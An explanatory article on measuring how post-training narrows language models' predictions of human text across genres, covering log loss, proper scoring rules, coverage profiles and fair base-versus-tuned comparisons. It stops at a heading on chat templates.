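# Measuring how post-training changes a language model's prediction of human text across genres

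## Language models as forecasters of text, and what post-training does to them

A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of a text, based on the text so far. Developers make today's large models in two phases. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a base model, which forecasts how documents of many kinds continue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, holds a conversation and declines some requests. The post-trained model is usually worse at forecasting human writing than the base model it started from, as Li, Shi and colleagues found in *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) on text ranging from web pages to chat logs.

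This raises the questions of how much of the base model's predictive coverage post-training removes and which metrics show the loss. Predictive coverage is the model's ability to assign reasonable probability to the full range of things people write, and it can shrink even while some metrics remain good. Researchers who simulate survey respondents, writers who want more than one kind of story, and developers who train new models on synthetic text all rely on this coverage, as does anyone who reads a model's probabilities as an estimate of its uncertainty.

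### Tokens and the probability of a document

Models work in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to a word with the space before it. Words in other languages break into smaller pieces. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a German example in which 12 words become 27 tokens. In the book's example of prediction, a model given the words "So long and thanks for" assigns the next token a probability of .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities, and "the" gets .77.

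Multiplying such probabilities gives the probability of a longer stretch. For "all the" that is .44 × .77, or about .34. In general, for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T,

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁),

where the bar means "given". Nothing in this step is an approximation. As long as one token marks the end of a document, a forecaster of next tokens is also a forecaster of whole documents.

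A program can use these probabilities to generate text or to score text that a person has written. To generate text, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, and repeats. To score text, it looks up the probability of the token the person used, appends that token even if another was more probable, and moves on to the next. Scoring works like a game in which a player guesses the next word of a hidden passage, learns the right one, and guesses again. Jurafsky and Martin trace this game to Claude Shannon, who helped to formalise word prediction in the late 1940s.

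When a language model generates text, it conditions on its own earlier choices, so it tends to stay where its probabilities are high. Scoring a fixed human text instead requires it to predict the writer's choices, to which it may assign low probability. A model can therefore assign very high probability to its own output but predict human text poorly, as Li and colleagues report for assistants.

Users who generate text often first adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the four probabilities above (.44, .33, .15, .08) become about .58, .33, .07 and .02. At T = 2, they become about .35, .30, .20 and .15. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it, but neither changes the order of the tokens. T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.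 The same adjustment also works when scoring a fixed text.

### Log loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The probability of a whole document is too small to be handy. A thousand tokens at .25 each come to 2 to the power of minus 2,000. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Minus the base-2 logarithm of a token's probability is its surprisal, in bits: one bit for a probability of one half, two bits for a quarter, and one more for each further halving. Log loss is the average surprisal over the text. Lower is better. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.)

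In this example, a model is given the first five words of "So long and thanks for all the fish" and predicts the last three. The textbook gives probabilities of .44 for "all" and .77 for "the", and we assume .50 for "fish". We also assume a hypothetical tuned version of the same model that has moved most of the probability of "all" to other words, leaving it at .05.

| Token | Base: probability | Base: bits | Tuned: probability | Tuned: bits |
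|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | .44 | 1.18 | .05 | 4.32 |
| the | .77 | 0.38 | .77 | 0.38 |
| fish | .50 | 1.00 | .50 | 1.00 |
| Whole phrase | .169 | 2.56 | .019 | 5.70 |

Dividing by three tokens gives a log loss of 0.85 bits per token for the base model and 1.90 for the tuned one. The difference, 1.05 bits per token, is the tuned model's excess log loss. All of it comes from one word, which post-training made unlikely. If the writer had put "the" after "for", the tuned model might well have had the lower log loss.

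Perplexity expresses log loss on another scale, as 2 to the power of the loss in bits or, equivalently, e to the power of the loss in nats. Here it is 1.81 for the base model and 3.73 for the tuned one. A perplexity of 3.73 means the tuned model did as well, on average, as a forecaster that spreads its probability evenly over 3.73 tokens at each step.

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If another tokenizer split "fish" in two and the whole phrase kept the same probability, the base model's loss would drop from 0.85 to 0.64 bits per token and its perplexity from 1.81 to 1.56, even though its forecast was no better. Bits per byte avoids this by dividing the total bits by the text's length in bytes. The three words and their spaces take 13 bytes, so the base model scores 0.20 bits per byte and the tuned model 0.44 under either tokenizer.

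A post-trained model and its base model usually share a tokenizer, so their per-token scores can be compared directly. Careful studies also keep other evaluation conditions the same. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) follows one small model through its training stages and scores the evaluation text with the same token IDs, context windows and positions each time, so little besides the weights differs between stages.

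Log loss also measures how compactly a model can store text. The total surprisal of a text is the number of bits a compression program needs to store it without error using the model's probabilities. Greene (2026) notes in *Compression and Intelligence* that practical methods come within a couple of bits of that figure on long sequences. Excess log loss is then the extra storage the tuned model would need for the same human text. Pretraining minimises log loss, so a base model's log loss measures how well it does the task it was trained for.

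Leading laboratories have recently begun to publish figures on how well their models predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's figures and proposed perplexity as a common measure across developers. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on later reinforcement learning. The published curves therefore describe base models and do not show how much turning those models into assistants worsens their predictions.

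### What each stage of post-training rewards

A base model does not work well as an assistant. *Instructions and Alignment* (O'Connor, 2025), a set of university lecture slides, reproduces two failures from early work on GPT models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with the dog crossing the road. These outputs are plausible as forecasts of text, since one exercise often follows another on a web page.

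Supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is normally the first step in post-training. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model on them with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for one open recipe. The model still forecasts text, but it now forecasts how a demonstrator would answer. The demonstrations come from a limited set of sources. People write some of them. For example, O'Connor's slides mention a collection of 204,000 prompt-response pairs from 3,000 volunteers in 65 languages. Developers make others by using templates to reformat existing datasets, and language models write a growing share.

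Preference tuning trains a model to give answers people prefer, rather than to match a given text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. An algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that its answers earn higher predicted rewards. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes these steps.

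Maximising reward is a different goal from forecasting text. Suppose people open letters of condolence in two ways, equally often, and the reward model gives the first opening 0.8 and the second 0.7. Log loss is lowest when the model gives each opening a probability of one half. The average reward is then 0.75, but it rises to 0.8 if the model always uses the first opening. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which keeps some probability on the second opening. Training still pushes the model towards the first, even though nobody thinks the second is bad.

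Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a reward model. It takes pairs of answers, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] ),

where p is the model in training, p₀ the model it started from, σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β a constant that sets how strongly the starting model holds the new one back. *WildTrace* (2026) summarises the aim as a higher likelihood for the preferred answer over the other. The word "over" deserves attention. Only the gap between the two terms counts, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. Nothing in the formula says where the freed probability should go.

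Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse or redirect harmful requests, generally using the methods above with different data. In one example from O'Connor's slides, researchers used a language model to paraphrase harmful questions and write safe answers, checked the results by hand, and mixed them into a large instruction-tuning dataset. Five hundred such examples were enough to reduce harmful output substantially. This training favors safe replies, while human replies to the same questions would vary much more.

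Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human judge with a program. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the program checks whether the maths answer matches, the tests pass or the agent finds the fact. The reward depends on the outcome and not the wording, so working that no person would write still receives the full reward if it ends in the right number.

Developers combine these stages in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through them. OLMo 2 goes through supervised tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning before DPO and ends with a further alignment stage. A result for one post-training recipe may therefore not hold for another.

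The distinction between base and post-trained models is also unclear. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open family of models whose base version was trained on instruction data and worked reasoning late in pretraining. The developers included this material to prepare the model for post-training. A comparison that starts from such a base model won't measure any narrowing this material has already caused. Other comparisons are impossible because developers don't always release the base model. *Olmo 3* cites Qwen 3 32B as an example.

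### Genre, coverage and narrowing

A genre here is a kind of text with its own conventions and source, such as fiction, news, forum posts, code or chat. *PALOMA* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark based on the point that held-out text is a mixture of such domains, and that perplexity on one need not extrapolate to others. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's recent figures cover 13 base models on one fixed dataset from the company's own codebase, so they don't measure how well the same models predict other genres, such as short stories.

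Coverage is the extent to which a model gives adequate probability to the full range of what people write or answer. A model narrows when it concentrates its probability on a smaller part of that range. Narrowing can happen between genres, when the model drifts towards chat-style answers whatever the setting, or within a single genre.

Poetry is a clear example of the second kind. *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?* (Walsh, Preus and Gronski, 2024) compares 5,760 poems by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, written in 24 forms on about 40 subjects, with about 3,700 poems from two American poetry websites. The models handled many forms competently. For example, apart from outliers, every GPT-4 sonnet had exactly 14 lines. But 59.6% of GPT-4's stanzas were quatrains (four-line stanzas), compared with 16.7% of the human ones, and about 65% of its lines rhymed, compared with 29% of the human lines. One request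 for a limerick, which has five lines, produced five rhymed quatrains.

The human sonnets followed the form less strictly. One by Bino A. Realuyo has 15 lines and ends on "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet." A model whose sonnets always stop at 14 lines presumably gives that last line very little probability, however good its own sonnets are.

These counts are limited evidence about post-training. Walsh and colleagues looked at generated poems without the probabilities behind them or a base model for comparison, so they cannot tell which part of training produced the habit. The human sample also has a different mix of forms, with 856 sonnets and 7 limericks, while each model wrote 120 of each. The researchers also warn that other prompts, such as ones naming a poet, seemed to change the results. The poems do show that a model can be skilled at one kind of writing and still have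 a narrow range.

Suppose that a fifth of the poems people write in some setting are in rhymed quatrains. A forecaster that gives this form a probability of .20 and everything else .80 has an average log loss of 0.72 bits per poem when predicting the form. An assistant that gives quatrains .90 and everything else .10 has an average loss of 2.69 bits. The assistant is far better on the quatrains, with a loss of 0.15 bits against 2.32, but worse on the other four fifths of the poems, with a loss of 3.32 bits against 0.32. On a test set of only rhymed quatrains, the narrowing would appear as an improvement.

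## Proper scoring rules and what each can see

A badly chosen score can make narrowing look like an improvement, even on a perfectly representative sample of human text. The theory of proper scoring rules addresses this problem. Its central requirement is that no forecast should score better on average than the true distribution. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the theory from a mathematical result of 1956 to its use in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

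### Proper and strictly proper rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast, which is a probability for each possible outcome, and the outcome that then occurs, and returns a number. Log loss is an example. Write L(p, q) for the expected loss of forecast p when outcomes really follow the distribution q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became a journal article in 2007, call a rule proper if

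L(q, q) ≤ L(p, q) for every p and q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = q. (They write scores as rewards, so their inequality points the other way.) For a language model, q is the distribution of what people write in some context and p is the model's forecast of it.

Suppose people end a certain kind of email with "Thanks" 50% of the time, "Best" 30%, "Regards" 15% and "Cheers" 5%. Suppose also that a base model gives these sign-offs probabilities of .48, .30, .16 and .06, and that post-training changes them to .90, .08, .019 and .001. The model's forecast has narrowed, meaning that it now assigns 90% of its probability to "Thanks", which people write only half the time.

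Averaging the probability that each model gave to the tokens people wrote rewards narrowing, unlike averaging the log probability. The mean probability is the linear score, which Gneiting and Raftery show is improper. The true distribution scores .5 × .5 + .3 × .3 + .15 × .15 + .05 × .05 = .365 on average, while the base model scores .357 and the narrowed model .477. A model that always gave "Thanks" a probability of 1 would score highest, at .50.

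### Why log loss is strictly proper

The expected log loss of forecast p is

L(p, q) = −Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ,

where the sum runs over the outcomes. If the forecast is perfect, this becomes −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, the entropy of q. Entropy is the loss that remains because people themselves vary. Subtracting it from the forecaster's loss gives

L(p, q) − L(q, q) = Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from truth to forecast, KL(q‖p). Log loss is strictly proper if the divergence is zero when p = q and positive otherwise.

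The proof needs one fact about logarithms: ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = pᵢ/qᵢ, multiply by qᵢ, and add up over all outcomes that can occur:

Σ qᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) ≤ Σ qᵢ (pᵢ/qᵢ − 1) = Σ pᵢ − Σ qᵢ ≤ 0.

The last step holds because the qᵢ add up to one and the pᵢ to at most one. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is never negative. It is zero only if every ratio pᵢ/qᵢ equals 1, which means that the forecast is the truth. (If the forecast gives zero probability to something that can happen, the divergence is infinite.)

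The entropy of the email sign-offs is 1.142 nats. The base model's expected log loss is 1.144 and the narrowed model's is 1.750, so their divergences from the true distribution are 0.002 and 0.608. A forecaster who knew only the four possible sign-offs and gave each a probability of .25 would have a loss of 1.386. The narrowed model's loss is higher than that, even though it gives the most common sign-off the highest probability.

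With real text nobody knows q, so nobody can compute the entropy or either divergence. Excess log loss avoids the problem, because the entropy is the same for both models and cancels:

L(tuned, q) − L(base, q) = KL(q‖tuned) − KL(q‖base).

The difference here is 0.607 nats. A positive excess log loss on a representative sample therefore means that the post-trained model's distribution is further from the distribution of human text, by KL divergence, than its base model's is.

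### Accuracy is proper, but not strictly

Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most probable outcome is the one that occurs. Both models rank "Thanks" first, so both have an accuracy of .50. The true distribution also scores .50 and no forecast scores higher, so accuracy is a proper score. It is not strictly proper, because every forecast that ranks "Thanks" first scores .50, whatever probabilities it assigns.

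Gneiting and Raftery treat accuracy as the zero-one score. Its divergence is the true probability of the most common outcome minus the true probability of the model's top prediction, so it is zero when the two are the same. Post-training can therefore move almost all of a model's probability onto its top prediction without changing accuracy. Changing the temperature doesn't affect accuracy either, because it preserves the order of the outcomes. Accuracy can even rise as a model's distribution narrows, if tuning also corrects the top prediction in some contexts.

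A geometric result explains the difference between the two kinds of rule. Every proper rule corresponds to a convex function G, which gives the best expected reward for each possible truth. The penalty for forecasting p when the truth is q is the gap at q between the graph of G and the line (or plane) that touches the graph at p. For a yes-or-no outcome where q is the true probability of yes, G for accuracy is the larger of q and 1 − q, and its graph is a V. The line that touches the V at .9 runs along its right arm from .5 to 1, so a forecast of .9 receives no penalty even if the truth is .55. For log loss, the graph is curved everywhere and the line touches it only at p, so any error is penalized.

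### The Brier and spherical scores

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, compares the whole forecast with a list that has a 1 for the outcome that occurred and a 0 for every other. The loss is the sum of the squared differences. If y is the outcome that occurred, this works out as

1 − 2p_y + Σ pᵢ².

The Brier score's divergence is Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², the squared distance between the forecast p and the true distribution q, which is zero only if they are equal. The spherical score is a reward, p_y/‖p‖, where y is the observed outcome and ‖p‖ is the square root of Σ pᵢ². Its expected shortfall is ‖q‖ − Σ pᵢqᵢ/‖p‖, which for a given q depends only on the angle between the vectors p and q. Two different probability vectors never point in the same direction, because each sums to one, so the spherical score is also strictly proper.

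The last row of the table below shows a modified version of the narrowed model's forecast, with the probability of "Cheers" cut from one in a thousand to one in a million and the difference added to "Best".

| Forecast | Accuracy | Log loss (nats) | KL from truth | Brier divergence | Spherical divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | .50 | 1.142 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base | .50 | 1.144 | 0.002 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
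| Narrowed | .50 | 1.750 | 0.608 | 0.2280 | 0.0765 |
| Narrowed, "Cheers" cut | .50 | 2.092 | 0.950 | 0.2276 | 0.0762 |

All three strictly proper scores register the change from base to narrowed, but they move in different directions after the cut. Log loss rises by 0.34 nats because the forecast probability of the outcome in one email in twenty falls from .001 to .000001. The Brier and spherical scores improve slightly because that fall has a negligible effect on them, while the extra probability for "Best" brings its forecast a little closer to .30.

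This behaviour follows from how each rule weights different decisions. Someone might carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above some threshold t, with a loss of t for carrying it needlessly and a loss of 1 − t for getting soaked. Gneiting and Raftery present a theorem by Schervish that, under mild conditions, every proper score for yes-or-no forecasts is a weighted total of such losses over all thresholds. Weighting all thresholds equally gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor. Weighting them by 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss. That weight is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 1,000 at a threshold of one in a thousand, and it keeps growing as t approaches zero. Accuracy puts all its weight on one half. Log loss is therefore the only one of the three that gives much weight to decisions that depend on small probabilities.

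Human text has many continuations that are individually rare but together make up a substantial share. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for ignoring such outcomes. One of 100 possible outcomes has a probability of .901 and each of the others .001, so the rare ones together occur about 10% of the time. A forecaster who gives the common outcome a probability of 1 and the other 99 zero has an infinite expected log loss. Its expected Brier score, written as a reward, is .8020, against a best possible .8119. With the spherical score, the figures are .9010 and .9011. Of the .0099 Brier penalty, .0098 comes from overstating the common outcome and only .0001 from giving zero to the other 99.

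Shao and colleagues want to train language models with these rules, but some of the rules are impractical to compute over whole texts. Log loss needs only the probability of the text that a person wrote, and it is the only proper rule with this property, apart from rescaling and terms that do not involve the forecast. The Brier and spherical scores also need the sum of squared probabilities over every possible text, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Shao and colleagues therefore apply the rule to each next-token forecast separately, where the sum has only 32,000 terms. The token-level version is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole texts right.

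### Two strictly proper rules can rank models differently

A strictly proper scoring rule gives the true distribution the best expected score, but it does not fix the order of the other distributions. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that strictly proper rules still vary considerably. No language model matches human writing exactly, so this limitation applies to every real comparison.

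Log loss and the Brier score rank two more forecasts of the email sign-offs in opposite orders. A pruned model assigns probabilities of .53, .31, .159999 and .000001, which is close to the truth for the common sign-offs but nearly eliminates "Cheers". A flat model assigns .35, .28, .22 and .15, spreading probability too evenly. The flat model has the lower log loss, at 1.229 nats against 1.634, but the pruned model has the lower Brier divergence, at .0036 against .0378.

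Someone who wants to predict the next email and can tolerate an occasional surprise may reasonably prefer the pruned model. But someone who wants to simulate how a population writes will not get "Cheers" from it in any practical number of samples. Coverage concerns this second use, so log loss is the more informative main score for it. Also reporting the Brier score helps show whether a loss comes from rare or common outcomes.

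The choice of scoring rule also matters in training. Shao and colleagues instruction-tuned Llama models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 52,000 demonstrations, replacing the usual log loss with the Brier or spherical score. They report that changing only the loss function can substantially improve the quality of generated text. These losses all have the same ideal solution, so the difference must come from how the models fall short of it.

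### The energy score and distances between texts

None of these rules gives credit for a near miss. If a person writes "Kind regards" and the model put most of its probability on "Regards", the forecast scores the same as if it had put that probability on a recipe. Some statisticians defend this, arguing that only the probability given to what happened should matter. Atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that account for how far the forecast was from the outcome.

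The energy score does so. It needs a way to represent each outcome as a point in space, such as an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes for a piece of text. The loss is

2 E‖X − y‖^α − E‖X − X′‖^α,

where y is the human text, X and X′ are two independent samples from the model, E is the average over samples, and α is a constant, usually 1. The first term measures how far the model's samples are from the human text. The second measures how far they are from each other, and because it comes with a minus sign, variety lowers the loss. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, describe the two terms as encouraging fidelity and diversity. The divergence has the same shape: twice the average distance between a model sample and a human text, minus the average distance between two model samples, minus the average distance between two human texts.

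If every pair of different outcomes is one unit apart, the energy score becomes the Brier score. The average distance between a sample and the human text is then 1 − p_y, and the average distance between two samples is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which gives 1 − 2p_y + Σ pᵢ² as before. We can therefore estimate a Brier score without the model's probabilities by counting how often a sample matches the human text and how often two samples match each other. The 2025 paper introduces BrierLM, a metric for language models that combines Brier scores and needs only samples. Exact matches between long texts almost never occur, so these counts are only useful for short stretches of text.

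The energy score is strictly proper for α between 0 and 2, but not at α = 2. There the loss reduces to twice the squared distance between the human text and the average of the model's samples, so it doesn't depend on how spread out the samples are. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (Jiang, Zang and Yu, 2026) illustrates this with two token forecasts that have the same average embedding. Both have a squared error of 1, but their halved Brier losses are 0.27 and 0.57. A model's samples could become much less varied without changing their average.

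Even with α = 1, the guarantee covers only the distribution of the embeddings. If the embedding puts two wordings in nearly the same place, a model that stops producing one of them will score almost the same. The energy score can also be weak evidence about spread in practice. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (Remy, Rossellini and colleagues, 2026) studies models that reconstruct images from noisy measurements. In a simple case where the model's average was off, the energy score changed much less with the spread of the forecasts than the paper's own loss did. On most of the paper's imaging problems, models trained with the energy score improved but remained overconfident. The paper is about training, but when a score barely changes with spread, detecting a difference in spread also takes more data.

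### The objection to log loss, and scores for a chosen region

Log loss has no upper limit, so a few rare events can dominate it. Shao, Meng and colleagues cite Selten, who made a similar criticism in 1998 and added that small changes in a forecast can have large effects. In the last row of the table above, "Cheers" accounts for 5% of the emails and a third of the total log loss. The result therefore depends on whether the rare event appears in the test set. A sample of 20 emails has a 36% chance of containing no "Cheers", in which case the model that has eliminated it will look as good as the other one or slightly better.

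The sensitivity is partly desirable. If a researcher wants to know whether a model still covers what people write, a forecast of one in a million for something that happens one time in twenty is a serious failure that the score should penalize. But a researcher may have good reason to care about one part of the distribution more than another, or to think that differences among very rare outcomes are mostly noise.

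Scoring only the cases with outcomes of interest rewards the wrong forecast. Suppose a researcher worried about rare sign-offs keeps only the emails that end in "Regards" or "Cheers". The forecast that scores best on that sample gives .75 to "Regards", .25 to "Cheers" and zero to the two sign-offs that 80% of people use. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in general, if one multiplies a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is the true distribution multiplied by that weight and rescaled, rather than the true distribution itself.

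They demonstrate the effect with a simulation in which one forecaster knows the true distribution in each case and another, the "extremist", makes the same forecast shifted far upwards. Over all cases, the first forecaster's mean log loss is 1.22 and the extremist's is 5.90. Over the highest 5% of outcomes, the losses are 2.30 and 1.88, so the extremist appears to be the better forecaster. A test set of only rhymed quatrains has the same flaw, because it also selects cases by their outcome.

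*Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails* (Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk, 2011) proposed two scores that concentrate on a region A and remain proper. Here p(A) is the total probability that the model gives A.

- The conditional likelihood score is −ln(p(y)/p(A)) if the outcome falls in A, and zero otherwise.
- The censored likelihood score is −ln p(y) if the outcome falls in A, and −ln(1 − p(A)) otherwise.

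The censored score keeps every case in the sample. For cases outside the region, it scores only the total probability the model gave to being outside. With "Regards" and "Cheers" as the region, the truth has an expected censored loss of 0.613 nats, the base model 0.614, the narrowed model 0.956 and the version with "Cheers" cut 1.301. The order is correct, and how each model divides its probability between "Thanks" and "Best" doesn't affect these losses.

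The reverse choice addresses the objection about rare events. If the region is "Thanks" and "Best", the two less common sign-offs count as a single outcome. Cutting the probability of "Cheers" to one in a million then raises the loss by only 0.007 nats instead of 0.34. The narrowed model still does much worse than the base model, because it assigns the combined outcome a probability of 2%, while people use one of those two sign-offs 20% of the time.

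Tuning could narrow a model's predictions by suppressing a whole style of writing evenly, and only the censored score would detect it. Suppose tuning makes both "Regards" and "Cheers" ten times rarer, at .015 and .005. Their ratio is still three to one, so the conditional score is perfect, but the censored score is 0.298 nats above the true distribution's. In *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2023; published in a statistics journal in 2026), De Punder, Diks and colleagues prove that, in general, using the conditional distribution on a region loses strict propriety there, while censoring preserves it.

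In an earlier working paper, *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails* (2008), Diks and colleagues tested the scores on 10,000 simulated series of 2,000 observations each, drawn from a normal distribution. They compared the correct normal forecast with one that had fatter tails. The log score, when simply weighted towards the lower tail, favoured the fatter-tailed forecast almost every time. Both new scores favoured the normal forecast, and the censored score separated the two forecasts more clearly.

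A region score does not make it easier to tell which of two models is better overall. Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests using plain log loss were often more likely to detect the better forecast than tests using region-weighted scores, even when the region was far out in the tail. The Neyman–Pearson lemma explains why. When one of two candidate distributions generated the data, the most powerful test adds up the differences in log probability, which is what comparing log losses does. No language model matches the distribution of human text exactly, so the lemma doesn't strictly apply, but *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) discusses simulations in which weighting brought no systematic gain when both forecasts were wrong.

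Region scores help locate where a loss occurs. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) applies the censored score to each tail of a forecast to check whether an adjustment improves both tails or only moves probability from one to the other. A study of fiction could do the same with happy and unhappy endings, for example. It would have to choose the regions before looking at the results, and estimate p(A) by sampling because there are too many possible unhappy endings to add up their probabilities.

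### The coverage profile

Another response to the dominance of rare events is to stop averaging and count failures. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile of a model p for a distribution q as

Cov_N = the probability, for a text y drawn from q, that q(y)/p(y) ≥ N.

When q is human writing, the coverage profile is the share of what people write that the model produces at least N times less often than people do. Lower is better, despite the name. N comes from Best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws N answers from a model and keeps the best. If a model produces a good answer 100 times too rarely, a user needs roughly 100 times as many attempts to get it. Chen and colleagues prove that Best-of-N succeeds if the model's coverage profile is good, and fails if it isn't.

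In the sign-off example, the narrowed model makes "Best" 3.75 times too rare, "Regards" 7.9 times and "Cheers" 50 times.

| Forecast | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowed | .50 | .20 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowed, "Cheers" cut | .50 | .20 | .05 | .05 | .05 |

The table separates how much human writing a model underpredicts from how severely it does so. A single column can be misleading, since the narrowed model looks perfect at N = 100.

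Average log loss does not determine the coverage profile. The mean of log(q(y)/p(y)) over human texts is the KL divergence, while the coverage profile describes the upper tail of its distribution, which can differ greatly between models with the same mean. Suppose one model makes half of all human stories 1.9 times too rare and the other half correspondingly more common, while a second model makes 1% of stories a million times too rare and hardly changes the rest. Both have a divergence of about 0.13 nats, but Cov₂ is zero for the first model and 1% for the second, whose Cov_N remains 1% up to N = 1,000,000.

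Chen and colleagues show that the mean does limit Cov_N, which is at most KL/(ln N − 1) for N above e (about 2.72). For the narrowed model at N = 10, this bound is .47, far above the actual value of .05. The bound also becomes useless for long texts, because the divergence of a whole text generally grows with its length.

A model can also have an enormous log loss and still have good coverage. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 cases and never appears in the training data. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives it zero probability, so its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage fails on only one case in 10,000. Chen and colleagues use an example of this type to make the argument, which is another form of the complaint that log loss is unbounded.

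They also trained models on a graph reasoning task. KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage was a better predictor than KL of whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to sequence length, but the coverage profile did not. This is a single artificial task with a known true distribution, so the results show that coverage can worsen while KL improves, but not how often this happens on ordinary prose.

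The coverage profile is hard to use on human text mainly because nobody knows q(y), the true probability that someone would write a particular story. Subtracting one model's log loss from another's cancels this unknown term, but the coverage profile still depends on it. The base model's probability can stand in for q(y) in the ratio, with the texts still drawn from people. The result is the share of human texts that post-training made at least N times less probable. This measures what tuning removed, but not what the base model already lacked.

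Length also affects this measure. An excess log loss of only 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token story, which makes the story about 150 times less probable. Nearly every long document may therefore exceed any ordinary N. The measure is easier to interpret on short answers or single tokens. In the earlier example of "all the fish", tuning made "all" 8.8 times less probable and left the probabilities of the other two words unchanged, so a third of the tokens fail at N = 5 and none at N = 10.

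## Designing a fair before-and-after comparison across genres

Excess log loss measures the effect of post-training only if nothing else differs between the two scores. But the models may also differ in their pretraining, in how much of each document they are given as context, or in whether their training data included the test text. Each step in the table prevents one such difference, or one statistical mistake, from affecting the result.

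| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Pair each post-trained model with its own base model | Counting differences in pretraining as effects of tuning |
| Use text that people wrote after all training ended | Scoring memory instead of prediction |
| Score in bits per byte | Letting the tokenizer change the result |
| Fix the context length | Favouring the model that has read more of the document |
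| Run the post-trained model with and without its chat template, and report both | Mistaking an unfamiliar format for a lost ability |
| Subtract losses document by document, and resample whole documents | Missing real differences, or finding ones that are only chance |

### Models, texts and context

A model's name doesn't always show which checkpoint it was trained from. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 models with the checkpoints they started from. The s1.1 reasoning models, for example, were trained from Qwen's instruction-tuned models, so comparing the two measures only the effect of the added reasoning training. Measuring the effect of all post-training requires a comparison with Qwen's base model.

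Old test text can bias the comparison in either direction. If the base model memorised a story and post-training disrupted that memory, part of the increase in log loss comes from forgetting that story. If the post-training data included the test articles, the post-trained model appears to predict text better than it does. The test text therefore needs to be newer than the end of post-training, which can fall many months after the end of pretraining.

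AI assistants write some of the new text that appears online, and a post-trained model probably predicts their prose well. A forum sample with many machine-written posts would make the model seem better at predicting human text than it is, so researchers need sources whose authorship they can check.

Bits per byte matters even when the two models share a tokenizer, because the average token covers a different amount of text in code than in fiction. Magnusson and colleagues, who created the Paloma benchmark, consider it a partial remedy and prefer to give every model the same vocabulary. One reason is that an evaluation normally scores only one way of splitting the text into tokens, although the model also gives some probability to other splits of the same text.

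Language models usually predict text better when they have more context. Magnusson and colleagues score each document separately and cut long ones into pieces that don't overlap. The opening words of each piece then have no context, which raises the loss on novels more than on short forum posts. This affects both models in a pair, so it distorts a before-and-after comparison less than a comparison between genres. The before-and-after comparison is unfair if the two models get pieces of different lengths, if a chat template takes up part of one model's context window, or if the software adds a start-of-document marker for only one model.

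### The chat template, and whether the test suits an assistant

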